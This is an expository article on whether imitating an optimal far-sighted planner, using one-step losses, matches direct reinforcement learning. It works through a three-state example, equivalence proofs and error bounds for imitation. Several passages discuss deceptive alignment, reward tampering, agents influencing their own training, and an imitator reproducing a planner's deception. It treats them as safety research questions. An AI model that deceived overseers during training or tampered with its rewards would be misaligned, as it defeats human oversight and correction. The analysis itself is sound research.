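# Imitating an Optimal Far-Sighted Policy and Optimizing Its Objective: Same Behavior, Remaining Differences

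## The question and the terms it needs

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a computer system to make a series of decisions. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training shifts it towards the actions that earned more. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task, and training brings the system's choices closer to the expert's. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, attributes the difference to whether a human expert can supply scores for the system's behavior or demonstrations of the task. The two methods can produce similar behavior when the expert is an excellent long-range planner, because a system that copies such an expert perfectly also carries out its long-range plans. Researchers in AI safety disagree about how the copy still differs from a system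 that learned to plan for itself, and about whether any remaining difference makes the copy safer.

Suppose one network learns only to predict the move a strong chess engine would play in a given position, while another plays against itself and learns from its wins and losses. For the self-taught network, a win on move 60 reinforces the sacrifice on move 20 that made it possible. The predictor's training scores each guess separately, regardless of the rest of the game, so one might expect it to play short-sighted chess.

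In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. They used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to label each position with the move it judged best and with an estimated chance of winning for every legal move. They trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on these labels one position at a time, in shuffled order, so training never connected a move with the later course of its game. Their largest network did no explicit search through future moves when it played. It still reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and found the entire solution to 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, solved 95.6% with search. Without search, its move-choosing network solved 56.1% and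 its position-judging network 82.0%.

These numbers come from the network that learned to predict each move's winning chances, not the one that learned to predict the engine's move directly, though both learned from one position at a time. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading much into comparisons between engines that differ in training method, inputs and use of search. AlphaZero's network is also about a tenth the size of theirs. The network was an imperfect copy of Stockfish, which solved 99.8% of the puzzles when given the same thinking time it had when labeling the training positions. Still, a network scored on one move at a time can clearly play chess well over many moves.

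### States, rewards and returns

A *state* is the situation in which a decision takes place, such as a chess position. An *action* is one of the choices open in that state, and a *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and moves on to another state or ends the run. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

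$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 counts as 4.5 if it arrives one step from now and 4.05 if it arrives two steps from now. With γ = 0, only the present step's reward counts.

The *optimal action value*, Q*(s,a), is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When each action leads to one definite next state s′, it satisfies

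$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

and if the action ends the episode the second term is zero. (When chance decides what comes next, the second term is an average over the possible next states.) Anyone who knew Q* would have no further need to plan, since picking the action with the highest value in each state already gives the highest return.

The *planner* is the optimal far-sighted policy, which picks an action with the highest Q* in every state. Stockfish is a rough real-world stand-in for it, very strong but not optimal. The *direct optimizer* learns by reinforcement learning on the planner's objective, the return. The *imitator* learns to match the planner's actions using a *one-step loss*, which scores each action alone and passes no credit back from later steps.

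The usual one-step loss is −log π(a|s), the negative logarithm of the probability the imitator assigns to the planner's action. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training an imitator this way on recorded demonstrations is called behavioral cloning, which *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes as minimizing "the one-step deviation between the learner and the expert".

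The question applies to AI agents that people are training now. According to *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), developers commonly train terminal agents, which are language models that operate a computer through typed commands, to imitate recorded runs by a stronger teacher model. The student's loss is the sum of −log π over the steps of each run, where the state is the whole history of commands and outputs so far.

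### A world with three states

A small example with three states, A, B and C, shows how the imitator and the direct optimizer come to behave the same and where they could differ. Each episode starts in A, and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cash in | 1 | episode ends | 1 |
| A | build | 0 | B | 4.5 |
| B | left | 5 | episode ends | 5 |
| B | right | 5 | episode ends | 5 |
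| B | slip | 0 | C | 4.05 |
| C | recover | 0 | B | 4.5 |
| C | give up | 0.5 | episode ends | 0.5 |

The values follow from the equation for Q*, working backward from the end. In B, left and right each give a reward of 5 and end the episode, so each is worth 5. Recovering in C gives no reward but leads to B, so it is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Slipping leads to C, so it is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. Building in A leads to B, so it is also worth 4.5, while cashing in is worth 1. The planner therefore builds, then goes left or right, which are equally good, and never enters C.

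A learner that maximizes only immediate reward follows a rule that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write as π(s) = argmax r(s, π(s)). They note that this amounts to setting γ = 0. In A, this learner compares an immediate reward of 1 with 0 and cashes in, for a return of 1 when 4.5 was available. In C it would give up, since 0.5 now is more than 0 now.

The imitator's loss in the same state also covers a single step, but it contains no rewards, so the immediate reward of 1 that attracts the greedy learner doesn't affect it. The demonstrations pair A with "build", so the loss in A is −log π(build|A). Using natural logarithms, this is 0.69 if the imitator builds with probability 0.5 and 0.11 if it builds with probability 0.9. It reaches zero only when the imitator always builds. Training therefore pushes the imitator towards building, and it ends up giving up an immediate reward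 for a larger one later, even though the larger reward appears nowhere in its training.

The same thing happens with *approval*, a score given to an action when it is taken, often based on its predicted consequences. Suppose an overseer who knows Q* scores building at 4.5 and cashing in at 1. A learner that maximizes only its next score will build. In Farquhar and colleagues' proposal, the overseer does not know Q* and has to estimate how useful an action will be without looking at its actual outcome, but the structure is the same. They remark that agents with short-sighted training can still have policies that work over long horizons, just as language models that learn to predict one word-piece at a time write coherent paragraphs. Each of these cases requires looking ahead. With imitation and approval, the planner or overseer does this before training, and the label or score contains the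 result.

The direct optimizer has to work it out from rewards, for example by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The learner keeps a table of estimated action values, all zero at first. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Suppose each update replaces the old estimate entirely. In its first episode, the learner builds and then goes left. The estimate for building stays at 0, because every estimate for B was still 0 when it arrived there, and the estimate for left becomes 5. In its second episode, it cashes in and records 1. Cashing in now has a higher estimate than building, so a learner that always took the action with the highest estimate would cash in forever. If it sometimes tries other actions, it will build again, and this time the update gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because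 the estimate for going left at B is now 5. From then on the direct optimizer builds, as the imitator does.

### Short-sighted training, short-sighted thinking

*Myopic training* scores each action only at its own step. The imitator's training and training on approval are both myopic. A trained system has *myopic cognition* if it does not choose actions for the sake of their long-run consequences. People often confuse the two because the terms are similar, and the A-B-C world shows why they should be kept separate.

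Two imitators can both have zero loss in A but choose their actions differently. One has stored the entry "in A, build". The other computes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, compares it with 1, and builds because 4.5 is larger. Myopic training doesn't favor either one. If the rewards in B dropped from 5 to 0.5 and the second system could detect the change, it would compare 0.45 with 1 and cash in, while the first would go on building. A third imitator might build because it predicts that the planner would, and make that prediction by doing the planner's arithmetic. It would also switch to cashing in. So an experiment that changes the rewards can expose a stored entry, but it can't distinguish a system that optimizes the return from one that only predicts what a planner optimizing it would do.

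Storing an answer for each state is the obvious solution in a world of three states, but it is impossible in chess. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles appeared in the training set, and nearly every new game soon reaches positions that no one has played before. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their networks contain an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. That is very different from a list of answers, but it remains unclear whether the networks do anything like looking ahead move by move.

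Short-sighted thinking is less precisely understood than the definition above suggests. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic cognition from myopic training, which might produce it but does not guarantee it, and acknowledges that nobody has characterized myopic cognition precisely. A 2023 post, *how llms are and are not myopic* (a human's ideas, by its own note, in text mostly written by GPT-4), distinguishes three versions. A system might not think about the future at all, might think about it but place no value on it, or might choose its actions without regard to any of their effects. Chess shows how the first version differs from the other two. To predict the best move, a network probably has to consider the opponent's replies several moves ahead, so it thinks about the future regardless of what it values.

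Myopic cognition, in the sense used here, can include a lot of reasoning about the future. An imitator that calculates ten moves ahead to predict Stockfish's move is still myopic, as long as its objective is to predict correctly rather than to win. The distinction matters for safety because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a system behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. A system that never acts for the sake of later consequences would seem to have no reason to do this, although *Open Problems with Myopia* lists several ways this argument could fail.

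### Where the question came from

The question took its present form in 2020, when Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published a post against the idea that myopic training makes powerful systems safer. Supporters of the idea hoped that agents never credited for long-run consequences wouldn't learn dangerous long-run plans. Ngo replied that a supervisor who wants a capable agent must score its actions by their predicted long-run consequences, so the agent benefits from planning whether or not its training is myopic. He also gave a formula that turns any approval function into a reward function with the same optimal behavior. In a comment on the post, Abram Demski, another researcher, extended the argument to imitation. He saw no significant difference between ordinary Q-learning and myopic imitation of a Q-learner, and he thought it misleading to call the imitator myopic. Others in the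 discussion objected that two systems can behave the same way and still differ internally.

If Demski is right about the end point of successful training, any difference between the imitator and the direct optimizer has to come from somewhere else. There are three possible sources.

One difference is behavior in *off-distribution states*, those that training did not cover. The planner never visits C, so its demonstrations don't include C, and the imitator's loss has no term for what to do there. If the imitator slips in B and ends up in C, nothing in its training favors recovering (worth 4.5) over giving up (worth 0.5), so its choice depends on how its network generalizes. A direct optimizer that experiments will have slipped many times during training and learned to recover. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of every variant of behavioral cloning in robotics,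 where a slightly misaligned grasp can take a robot into a state its demonstrations don't cover. In this respect the imitator looks less reliable than the direct optimizer, which counts against the claim that it is safer.

Another candidate is the incentive to change one's own future inputs. The direct optimizer gets credit in A for the reward it later collects in B, so training reinforces anything it does in A that raises that reward, including things its designers would not want. The imitator's loss in B has no effect on the score of its action in A. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, an imitator of this kind would never give a human a simple plan just to make the human easier to imitate while carrying it out. It is less clear how much the missing incentive matters when the planner has the incentive and acts on it, since a faithful imitator would copy those actions too.

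The last is the path that training takes. In the Q-learning run above, the direct optimizer preferred to cash in for a period before credit arrived from B. The imitator had no such period, and its probability of building simply rose. Both finished with the same policy in A, but a network's habits and goals may depend on what it was doing while they formed.

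## Proof that the two select the same behavior, and its conditions

The general proof first shows that an imitator with no avoidable loss produces the same episodes as the planner, with the same probabilities. It then shows that a policy achieves the highest possible return exactly when every action it takes has the highest Q* available in that state. The planner always takes such actions, so perfect imitation produces a policy that perfect optimization could also have found.

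### From matching actions to matching episodes

Write π* for the planner's policy, π for the imitator's, and p(s′|s,a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. An episode τ is a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The probability that the imitator produces it is a product with one factor for each thing that happens:

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0)\;\pi(a_0|s_0)\;p(s_1|s_0,a_0)\;\pi(a_1|s_1)\;\cdots$$

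The p factors belong to the environment and are the same for both policies. Only the π factors can differ.

In a state s, the imitator's average loss over the planner's actions is −Σₐ π*(a|s) log π(a|s). By Gibbs' inequality, this loss is smallest only when π(a|s) equals π*(a|s) for every action. If the planner always takes the same action in s, the minimum is zero. If it goes left half the time and right half the time, the minimum is 0.69. "Zero loss" is therefore shorthand for no loss above the minimum. The excess over the minimum is never negative in any state, so if the total excess is zero, the imitator matches the planner in every state that the planner reaches.

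Any episode that the planner can produce passes only through states that the planner reaches, where the two policies agree, so both give it the same probability. The probabilities of all the planner's episodes add up to 1, so the imitator gives every other episode probability 0. If episodes can go on forever, the same argument applies to the first n steps, for every n. The two policies therefore have the same distribution over episodes and the same average return.

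This argument uses neither the rewards nor the planner's optimality. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets up imitation in the same way, with a learner that sees no rewards and an expert that can be any policy. It also describes a standard bound on how much return the imitator loses. The bound is proportional to the fraction of steps on which the imitator disagrees with a deterministic expert, so it is zero when that fraction is zero.

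A perfect imitator produces the same distribution over episodes as the planner, so anything that depends only on the episode also has the same distribution, including the return under some other reward, the number of visits to C and any harm to bystanders. If the planner's best route involves deceiving someone, the imitator deceives them equally often. The imitator is therefore exactly as safe as the planner in the states the planner reaches.

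### Which policies earn the highest return

Let V*(s) be the highest Q* available in state s, and call d(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a) the *shortfall* of action a. The shortfall is never negative, and is zero exactly when a is one of the best actions. In B, with γ = 0.9, left and right each have a shortfall of 0, and slipping has a shortfall of 5 − 4.05 = 0.95.

The equation for Q* from the A-B-C example, rearranged, expresses each reward in these terms:

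$$r(s,a) = V^*(s) - d(s,a) - \gamma V^*(s')$$

Multiply the reward at step t by γ^t and add up the first T steps. The term −γV*(s₁) from the opening step cancels the term +γV*(s₁) from the next one, and so on down the line. What remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t = V^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t d(s_t,a_t) - \gamma^T V^*(s_T)$$

When outcomes are random, this holds on average. If the episode is over by step T, the last term is zero because no rewards remain. If the episode never ends but γ is below 1, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided rewards are bounded. In both cases, the return equals the best possible return from the starting state minus the sum of the discounted shortfalls. A policy therefore earns the highest return exactly when it takes only zero-shortfall actions in every state it reaches.

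Suppose an agent builds, slips once, recovers and goes left. Three steps after the start it earns 5, for a return of 0.729 × 5 = 3.645. The formula gives the same number. The best return from A is 4.5, and the one shortfall of 0.95 happens one step into the episode, so the return is 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 3.645.

Textbooks usually state a slightly stronger result, which covers every state and not only those the policy reaches. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) calls a policy optimal if its value is the highest possible in every state. It gives Bellman's principle of optimality, by which a policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, it picks an action that is best when the future is valued by V*. *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) states the same condition using Q*. A policy that builds, goes left and would give up if it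 were in C is not optimal in the textbook sense, but it earns the full 4.5 from A.

So the return from A doesn't determine what a finished policy does in C, whichever way the learner trained. The direct optimizer may have learned to recover while exploring, but a policy that doesn't recover would also maximize the same objective.

### Three one-step targets

The phrase "training on the planner one step at a time" can mean three different things, and the proof treats them differently.

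Cloning trains a policy to reproduce the planner's actions. If training is perfect, the learned policy must match the planner's in every state the planner reaches, including any randomness in how the planner chooses.

A learner can instead treat Q*(s,a) as an approval score and maximize it one step at a time. Perfect training can then produce any policy that takes only zero-shortfall actions. In B, such a policy can go left, go right, or mix the two in any proportion.

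The remaining option is to predict Q*(s,a), for instance by minimizing the squared error. Ruoss and colleagues' strongest chess network learned in roughly this way. Perfect training gives the right number for every action in the training data, including 4.05 for slipping, which the planner never does. To turn these numbers into a policy, someone has to add a rule for choosing an action, such as taking the one with the highest number, and a rule for breaking ties.

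With γ below 1, all three get the best return, but only imitation fixes the choice between equally good actions. Both directions in B earn 5. If the planner always goes left there, the imitator also always goes left, while the approval-trained learner and the direct optimizer may go right. Cloning penalizes differences that don't affect the return. If the planner picks left and right equally often and the imitator goes left with probability 0.9, the imitator's loss in B is 1.20, against a minimum of 0.69, though its return is the same.

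In reply to Demski, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, accepted that one-step training on a Q-function and ordinary Q-learning are equivalent as training setups. But he noted that if a Q-learner has some odd habit, a model that imitates it will have the same habit, while a model that optimizes the reward directly won't. The proof implies that an optimal planner can have such habits only in choices between equally good actions, because any other habit would lower its return. Real Q-learners are not optimal, so they can also have habits that lower their return. Cloning copies those just as faithfully, while further training on the return would tend to remove them.

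This qualifies Demski's claim that there is no significant difference between the two. The claim holds for the return, but the behavior can differ wherever the planner has more than one optimal action. Either method can be safer. Suppose that going right in B also destroys something valuable that the reward doesn't count. If the planner happens to go left, its imitator never destroys it, but a direct optimizer might. If the planner happens to go right, the imitator destroys it every time, but a direct optimizer might not. Copying fixes the choice, but the result is good only if the planner tends to choose well among optimal actions.

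### Ties without discounting

With γ = 1, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, which creates a tie that does affect the return. Recovering in C is now worth 5 because it leads back to B, where 5 is available. Slipping in B is therefore also worth 5, the same as going left or right.

An agent that always slips in B and always recovers in C takes only actions with the highest Q* available, so each has a shortfall of zero. Yet the agent cycles forever and never earns any reward. This happens because of the last term in the formula for the return. With γ = 1 and no end to the episode, V*(s_T) stays at 5 however large T becomes, so the return is 5 − 0 − 5 = 0.

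With γ = 1, the equation for Q* also no longer has a single solution. The value of B must equal the larger of 5 and the value of C, and the value of C must equal the larger of 0.5 and the value of B. Setting both to 5 satisfies these conditions, as does setting both to any larger number, such as 7. With γ = 0.9, going from B to C and back multiplies the value of B by 0.81, so the loop can't account for B's value, and the only solution for B is 5.

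*Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restores a unique solution by assuming that all policies are *proper*, which in the standard sense means certain to reach the end eventually. The slip-and-recover policy isn't proper, so the A-B-C world fails this assumption. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes a similar pathological case, in which the optimal action values Q* don't determine the optimal policy. An optimal policy still exists, as it always does when there are finitely many states and actions and the returns are finite.

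A time limit also solves the problem if the state includes the number of steps left. An agent in B with one step left gets 5 for going left and 0 for slipping, so the two actions no longer tie. The agent could still go around the loop for a while, but a policy with zero shortfalls would leave in time to collect the 5.

Cloning doesn't have this difficulty. When γ = 1, picking the action with the highest Q* no longer guarantees a good return, so the planner has to be defined by its return instead. A planner with the highest return must eventually go left or right, so its demonstrations contain the exit. A perfect imitator takes the exit too, because the argument that matching actions means matching episodes does not depend on γ. Here the planner's actions contain information that its exact action values lack. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network has a related problem in won positions, where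 many moves keep the win and the predicted winning chances give little reason to prefer those that finish the game.

When γ is slightly below 1, the tie disappears, but the gap is small. At γ = 0.99, slipping is worth about 4.9 and leaving is worth 5, so a learner that predicts these values with an error of 0.1 could misjudge which is better.

### Turning approval into a long-horizon reward

The proof so far starts from a long-horizon objective and finds one-step targets that lead to the same return. Ngo's formula goes in the opposite direction. Take any approval function M(s,a), whether or not it has anything to do with long-run consequences, and define the reward

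$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where the second term is zero if the action ends the episode. Ngo's claim is that M is the optimal action value for this reward. To check it, put M in place of Q* on the right-hand side of the equation for Q*:

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a') + \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a') = M(s,a)$$

So M solves the equation, and when γ is below 1 it is the only solution. Suppose two functions both solve it, and let D be the largest difference between them over all states and actions. The equation adds the same R to both, so they can differ only through the value of the next state, which differs by at most D and is multiplied by γ. Hence D is at most γD, which is only possible if D = 0. M is therefore the optimal action value for R, and a direct optimizer of R has the same optimal policies as a learner that maximizes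 M one step at a time.

The table applies the formula to the A-B-C world with γ = 0.9, for two approval functions. One is the planner's Q*. The other gives 1 to the planner's action and 0 to every other action, assuming that the planner would go left in B and recover in C. This second function scores imitation, which Ngo counts as a kind of approval, with the score depending on how far the agent departs from its supervisor.

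| State | Action | M = Q* | Reward from formula | M = match with planner | Reward from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cash in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | build | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | left | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | right | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | slip | 4.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| C | recover | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | give up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives back the original rewards of the A-B-C world when it starts from Q*, and gives a new long-horizon task when it starts from the match score. In the new task, building and going left earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, building and going right earns 0.1, and cashing in earns 0. A direct optimizer of these rewards would build and go left, no longer indifferent between left and right. A direct optimizer can therefore also have the planner's quirks if it is given a suitable reward.

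R gives −0.9 for slipping because slipping leads to C, where recovering scores 1, and the reward subtracts the discounted value of that score in advance. An agent that maximizes the return under R therefore gains nothing by steering towards states where high scores are available. Ngo admits that one-step training on M would do better than long-horizon training on R, because the long-horizon learner has to relearn what M already contained. The formula also requires the highest score in the next state, which is hard to compute when actions are continuous, though Ngo expects that a close approximation would usually be available.

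Maximizing a match score is exactly equivalent to cloning only when the planner doesn't randomize. If the planner goes left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, an agent that maximizes its expected match always goes left, while an imitator trained with the logarithmic loss copies the 60/40 split.

Piot and colleagues derived the formula in 2014, before Ngo's post, with an average over next states in place of a single next state. They called it the inverse Bellman equation. Their learner was a classifier that scores every action and is trained to give the expert's action the highest score. They observed that any such set of scores is the optimal action value for some reward. They then added a penalty to the classifier's one-step loss for scores that imply large rewards, because they assumed that the expert's true reward was zero most of the time. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning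 and Score-based Classification* also uses a reversed Bellman equation to obtain a reward from a classifier's scores. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) generalizes the link by showing that, when imitation and the recovery of rewards are suitably redefined, an explicit one-to-one mapping connects their solutions. *IQ-Learn* (2021) proves that, for any fixed policy, rewards correspond one-to-one with "soft" action values, which include a bonus for keeping choices random.

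Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, commented on Ngo's post that the formula's reward can depend on the action, and that a reward that depends only on states can't always replace it. In B, left and right both end the episode in the same state, so no reward on states alone can make left better than right, but the match score does.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves a stronger result for rewards that depend only on states. For any such reward with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, and any other discount factor in that range, there is a new reward on states with exactly the same optimal policies. The new reward is given by Ngo's formula with V* in place of M. The same behavior can thus be optimal at γ = 0.99 and at γ = 0.01, if the reward used at γ = 0.01 accounts for more of the future value. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses V*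 itself as the reward and lets the discount factor go to zero. Every policy that is then optimal was also optimal for the original problem, but some of the original optimal policies may no longer be optimal.

Turner also objected to using the formula to argue that approval-trained agents are as dangerous as reward-trained ones. If the scores M were drawn at random, the formula would still give a reward for which the resulting policy is optimal, yet nobody would conclude that this policy seeks power. The objection seems right. The converse shows that the discount factor used in training doesn't determine whether behavior is far-sighted, but it doesn't show whether a particular approval-trained agent makes dangerous long-run plans. That depends on how the overseer arrives at the scores, which Ngo's stronger argument addresses by claiming that useful scores have to reflect long-run consequences.

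### What the equivalence requires

The proof relies on six conditions, and the two learners can come apart if any of them fails.

- Training has to reach the exact minimum of the loss. An imitator that gives the planner's action a probability of 0.99 at each step will sometimes leave the planner's path, and how much return this costs depends on the length of the episode and on how easily the imitator can get back.

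- The problem has to be *realizable*, meaning that the learner's class of policies contains the planner. Foster and colleagues make this their standard assumption. Suppose the planner always goes left in B, and a small network can either learn to build in A or learn to prefer left to right in B, but has to choose at random in the other state. Both options have a loss of 0.69 per episode, so cloning has no reason to favor either. The network that builds earns 4.5, and the one that chooses at random in A earns 2.75 on average. A direct optimizer with the same limits would learn to build, because its training weights mistakes by their cost.

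- The imitator has to see whatever the planner's choices depend on. Suppose that only one of the two directions in B pays 5 in any given episode, and the other pays nothing. The planner can see which one pays and the imitator can't. The demonstrations go left half the time and right half the time, so the imitator guesses and earns 2.5 on average from B. Now add an action that reveals the paying direction and takes one step. A direct optimizer with the imitator's limited view would learn to use it and earn 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The planner never needs to look, so the imitator never learns to.

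- Training has to cover every state that the planner reaches, including rare ones. If one episode in a thousand started in C and the demonstrations happened to contain none of these, an imitator could have zero loss on its data and still give up in C. States that the planner never reaches don't need to be covered as long as the match is exact. As soon as the imitator makes any mistakes, they matter too.

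- The planner still has to be optimal in the environment where the imitator acts. If the reward for going left falls to 0.5 after the demonstrations, the imitator goes on building and going left, for a return of 0.45. A direct optimizer that trains in the changed world goes right and earns 4.5. A change in the objective has the same effect. With γ = 0.1, building is worth only 0.5, and cashing in would be better.

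- The learner must not be able to influence its own training. Ngo attaches this condition to his formula, which treats M as a fixed function. If an action can change later scores, only the direct optimizer gets credit for raising them. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward is secure, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, point out, and they can perform poorly when an agent is able to tamper with it.

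## Error bounds for imperfect imitation

The proof covers an imitator that has reached the exact minimum of its loss, but real training stops short of that. How much return an imperfect imitator loses depends on what happens after it makes a mistake, which the one-step loss doesn't measure.

An imitator in the A-B-C world might always build in A, but in B slip with probability 0.1 and otherwise go left. Its loss in B is −log 0.9 = 0.11. If it gives up whenever it lands in C, then the value of B is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.545, and its return from A is 0.9 × 4.545 = 4.09. If it always recovers, the value v of B satisfies v = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.81 × v, which gives v = 4.90 and a return of 4.41. Both versions have the same training loss, because the planner's demonstrations never include C. But the version that gives up falls short of the planner's return of 4.50 by 0.41, more than four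 times the shortfall of 0.09 for the version that recovers.

### Loss that grows with the square of the horizon

The classical analysis covers an episode of T steps, where T is the *horizon*, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting. Assume for now that the planner never randomizes. Let ε be the error rate on the planner's path, meaning the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the planner, averaged over the T states that the planner visits.

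Imagine both of them running side by side with the same luck, so that the environment responds identically whenever they act identically. They stay together until the imitator first departs from the planner's actions. The chance that this happens at a particular step is at most the error rate at that step, so the chance that it happens at any step is at most Tε. An imitator that never departs earns the planner's return. One that departs loses at most T, since no episode pays more than that. Therefore

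$$\text{loss of return} \;\le\; T\varepsilon \times T \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with T² and attributed the growth to *compounding errors*, small mistakes that lead an imitator into unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100. With T = 1,000 and the same error rate, it is 1,000, which is the entire return, so it no longer rules anything out. Late departures lose less return than early ones, which roughly halves the bound if errors are spread evenly, but the loss can still grow with T².

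Such growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for the number of mistakes in an earlier sequence-prediction example, and the formula applies to a string of identical symbols. The learner predicts each symbol by repeating the previous one, but switches symbols with probability ε. Over 100 symbols with ε = 0.01, it makes one mistake on average if it is always given the correct previous symbol. If it has to use its own previous output, a wrong symbol persists until another error switches it back, and the average rises to about 29.

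*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a controller that learns to steer from a person's driving. Once it drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera images no longer resemble the ones from training, and further errors become more likely. Bagnell also points out that T should stand for how long one mistake keeps causing trouble, which may be much shorter than the whole episode.

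The error rate ε can also overstate the problem, because it counts harmless disagreements between equally good actions, such as left and right in B. Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* uses this observation to show that good experts are easier to imitate. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, it bounds the loss by 2√ε T² for any expert, including one that randomizes. If the expert is close to optimal, it bounds the loss by 4εT³ plus the gap between the expert's return and the best return.

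The bound for a near-optimal expert, 4εT³, is tighter than the bound for an arbitrary expert, 2√ε T², whenever either is below T, the whole return. Both fall below T only when ε is less than 1/(4T²), and in that range 4εT³ is always smaller despite its higher power of T. Halving the bound on the loss requires halving the error rate with an optimal expert and quartering it with an arbitrary one. The proof for perfect imitation didn't use the planner's optimality, but here that optimality reduces the number of demonstrations the imitator needs.

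### Labels for the learner's own states

By the formula for the return in terms of shortfalls, a learner's loss of return is the sum of the shortfalls along its own path. The extra factor of T arises because cloning controls errors only along the planner's path. If a learner instead has an error rate of ε on its own path, and no mistake has a shortfall above u, then its expected shortfall at each step is at most uε and its total loss is at most uTε. Ross and colleagues also prove this bound. If the planner could repair any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the episode is, and the loss grows only in proportion to T.

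Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate on the imitator's own path. The first round is ordinary cloning. The imitator then runs on its own actions, and the planner labels every state the imitator visits with the action the planner would have taken there. These pairs are added to the dataset, a new imitator trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. Each label still scores one action at one step, so the training is myopic.

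In the A-B-C world, 1,000 episodes by the imitator that slips 10% of the time contain about 100 visits to C. The planner labels each visit "recover". Even if the next imitator slips just as often, it has learned to recover afterwards, and its return rises from 4.09 to 4.41.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the imitators loses no more than uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected so far, including unusual ones that early imitators reached. The guarantee can therefore be unhelpful if those states are too varied for any policy in the learner's class to handle. Bagnell reports that in a driving game, cloning left the road three or four times per lap no matter how much data it had, while DAgger, with the same number of labels, soon left it close to zero times per lap.

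DAgger requires a planner that can give the correct action in any state the learner reaches. Stockfish can easily do this for any chess position, but a human driver has to judge how to steer without the car responding. DAgger also gives little benefit when u is about as large as T, because then a single mistake loses most of the return even if the planner takes over immediately.

### Bounds on whole episodes

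For years, the T² bound was the standard theoretical reason to expect cloning to do badly on long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss has a much better guarantee when the problem is realizable.

The probability of an episode is a product of environment factors and policy factors, so its negative logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy has the lowest total. The remaining terms, −log π(a|s) summed over the steps, are the cloning loss. Minimizing this loss is therefore the same as maximum likelihood estimation (choosing the model that gives the observed data the highest probability) for the distribution over whole episodes. Each recorded episode is one sample from that distribution, regardless of its length.

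The bound uses the squared Hellinger distance between the planner's distribution over episodes and the imitator's:

$$D^2 = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P_{\pi^*}(\tau)} - \sqrt{P_{\pi}(\tau)}\right)^2$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no episode in common. Let Π be the learner's class of policies, |Π| the number of policies in it, and n the number of recorded episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of demonstrations, the imitator that minimizes the loss satisfies

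$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear in the bound. Suppose log(|Π|/δ) = 50 and n = 1,000,000. Then D² is at most 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001, so D is at most 0.01. The probability of any event differs between planner and imitator by at most D, here 0.01. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) state in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, for any score between 0 and 1 given to an episode, the imitator's average score is at most D below the planner's.

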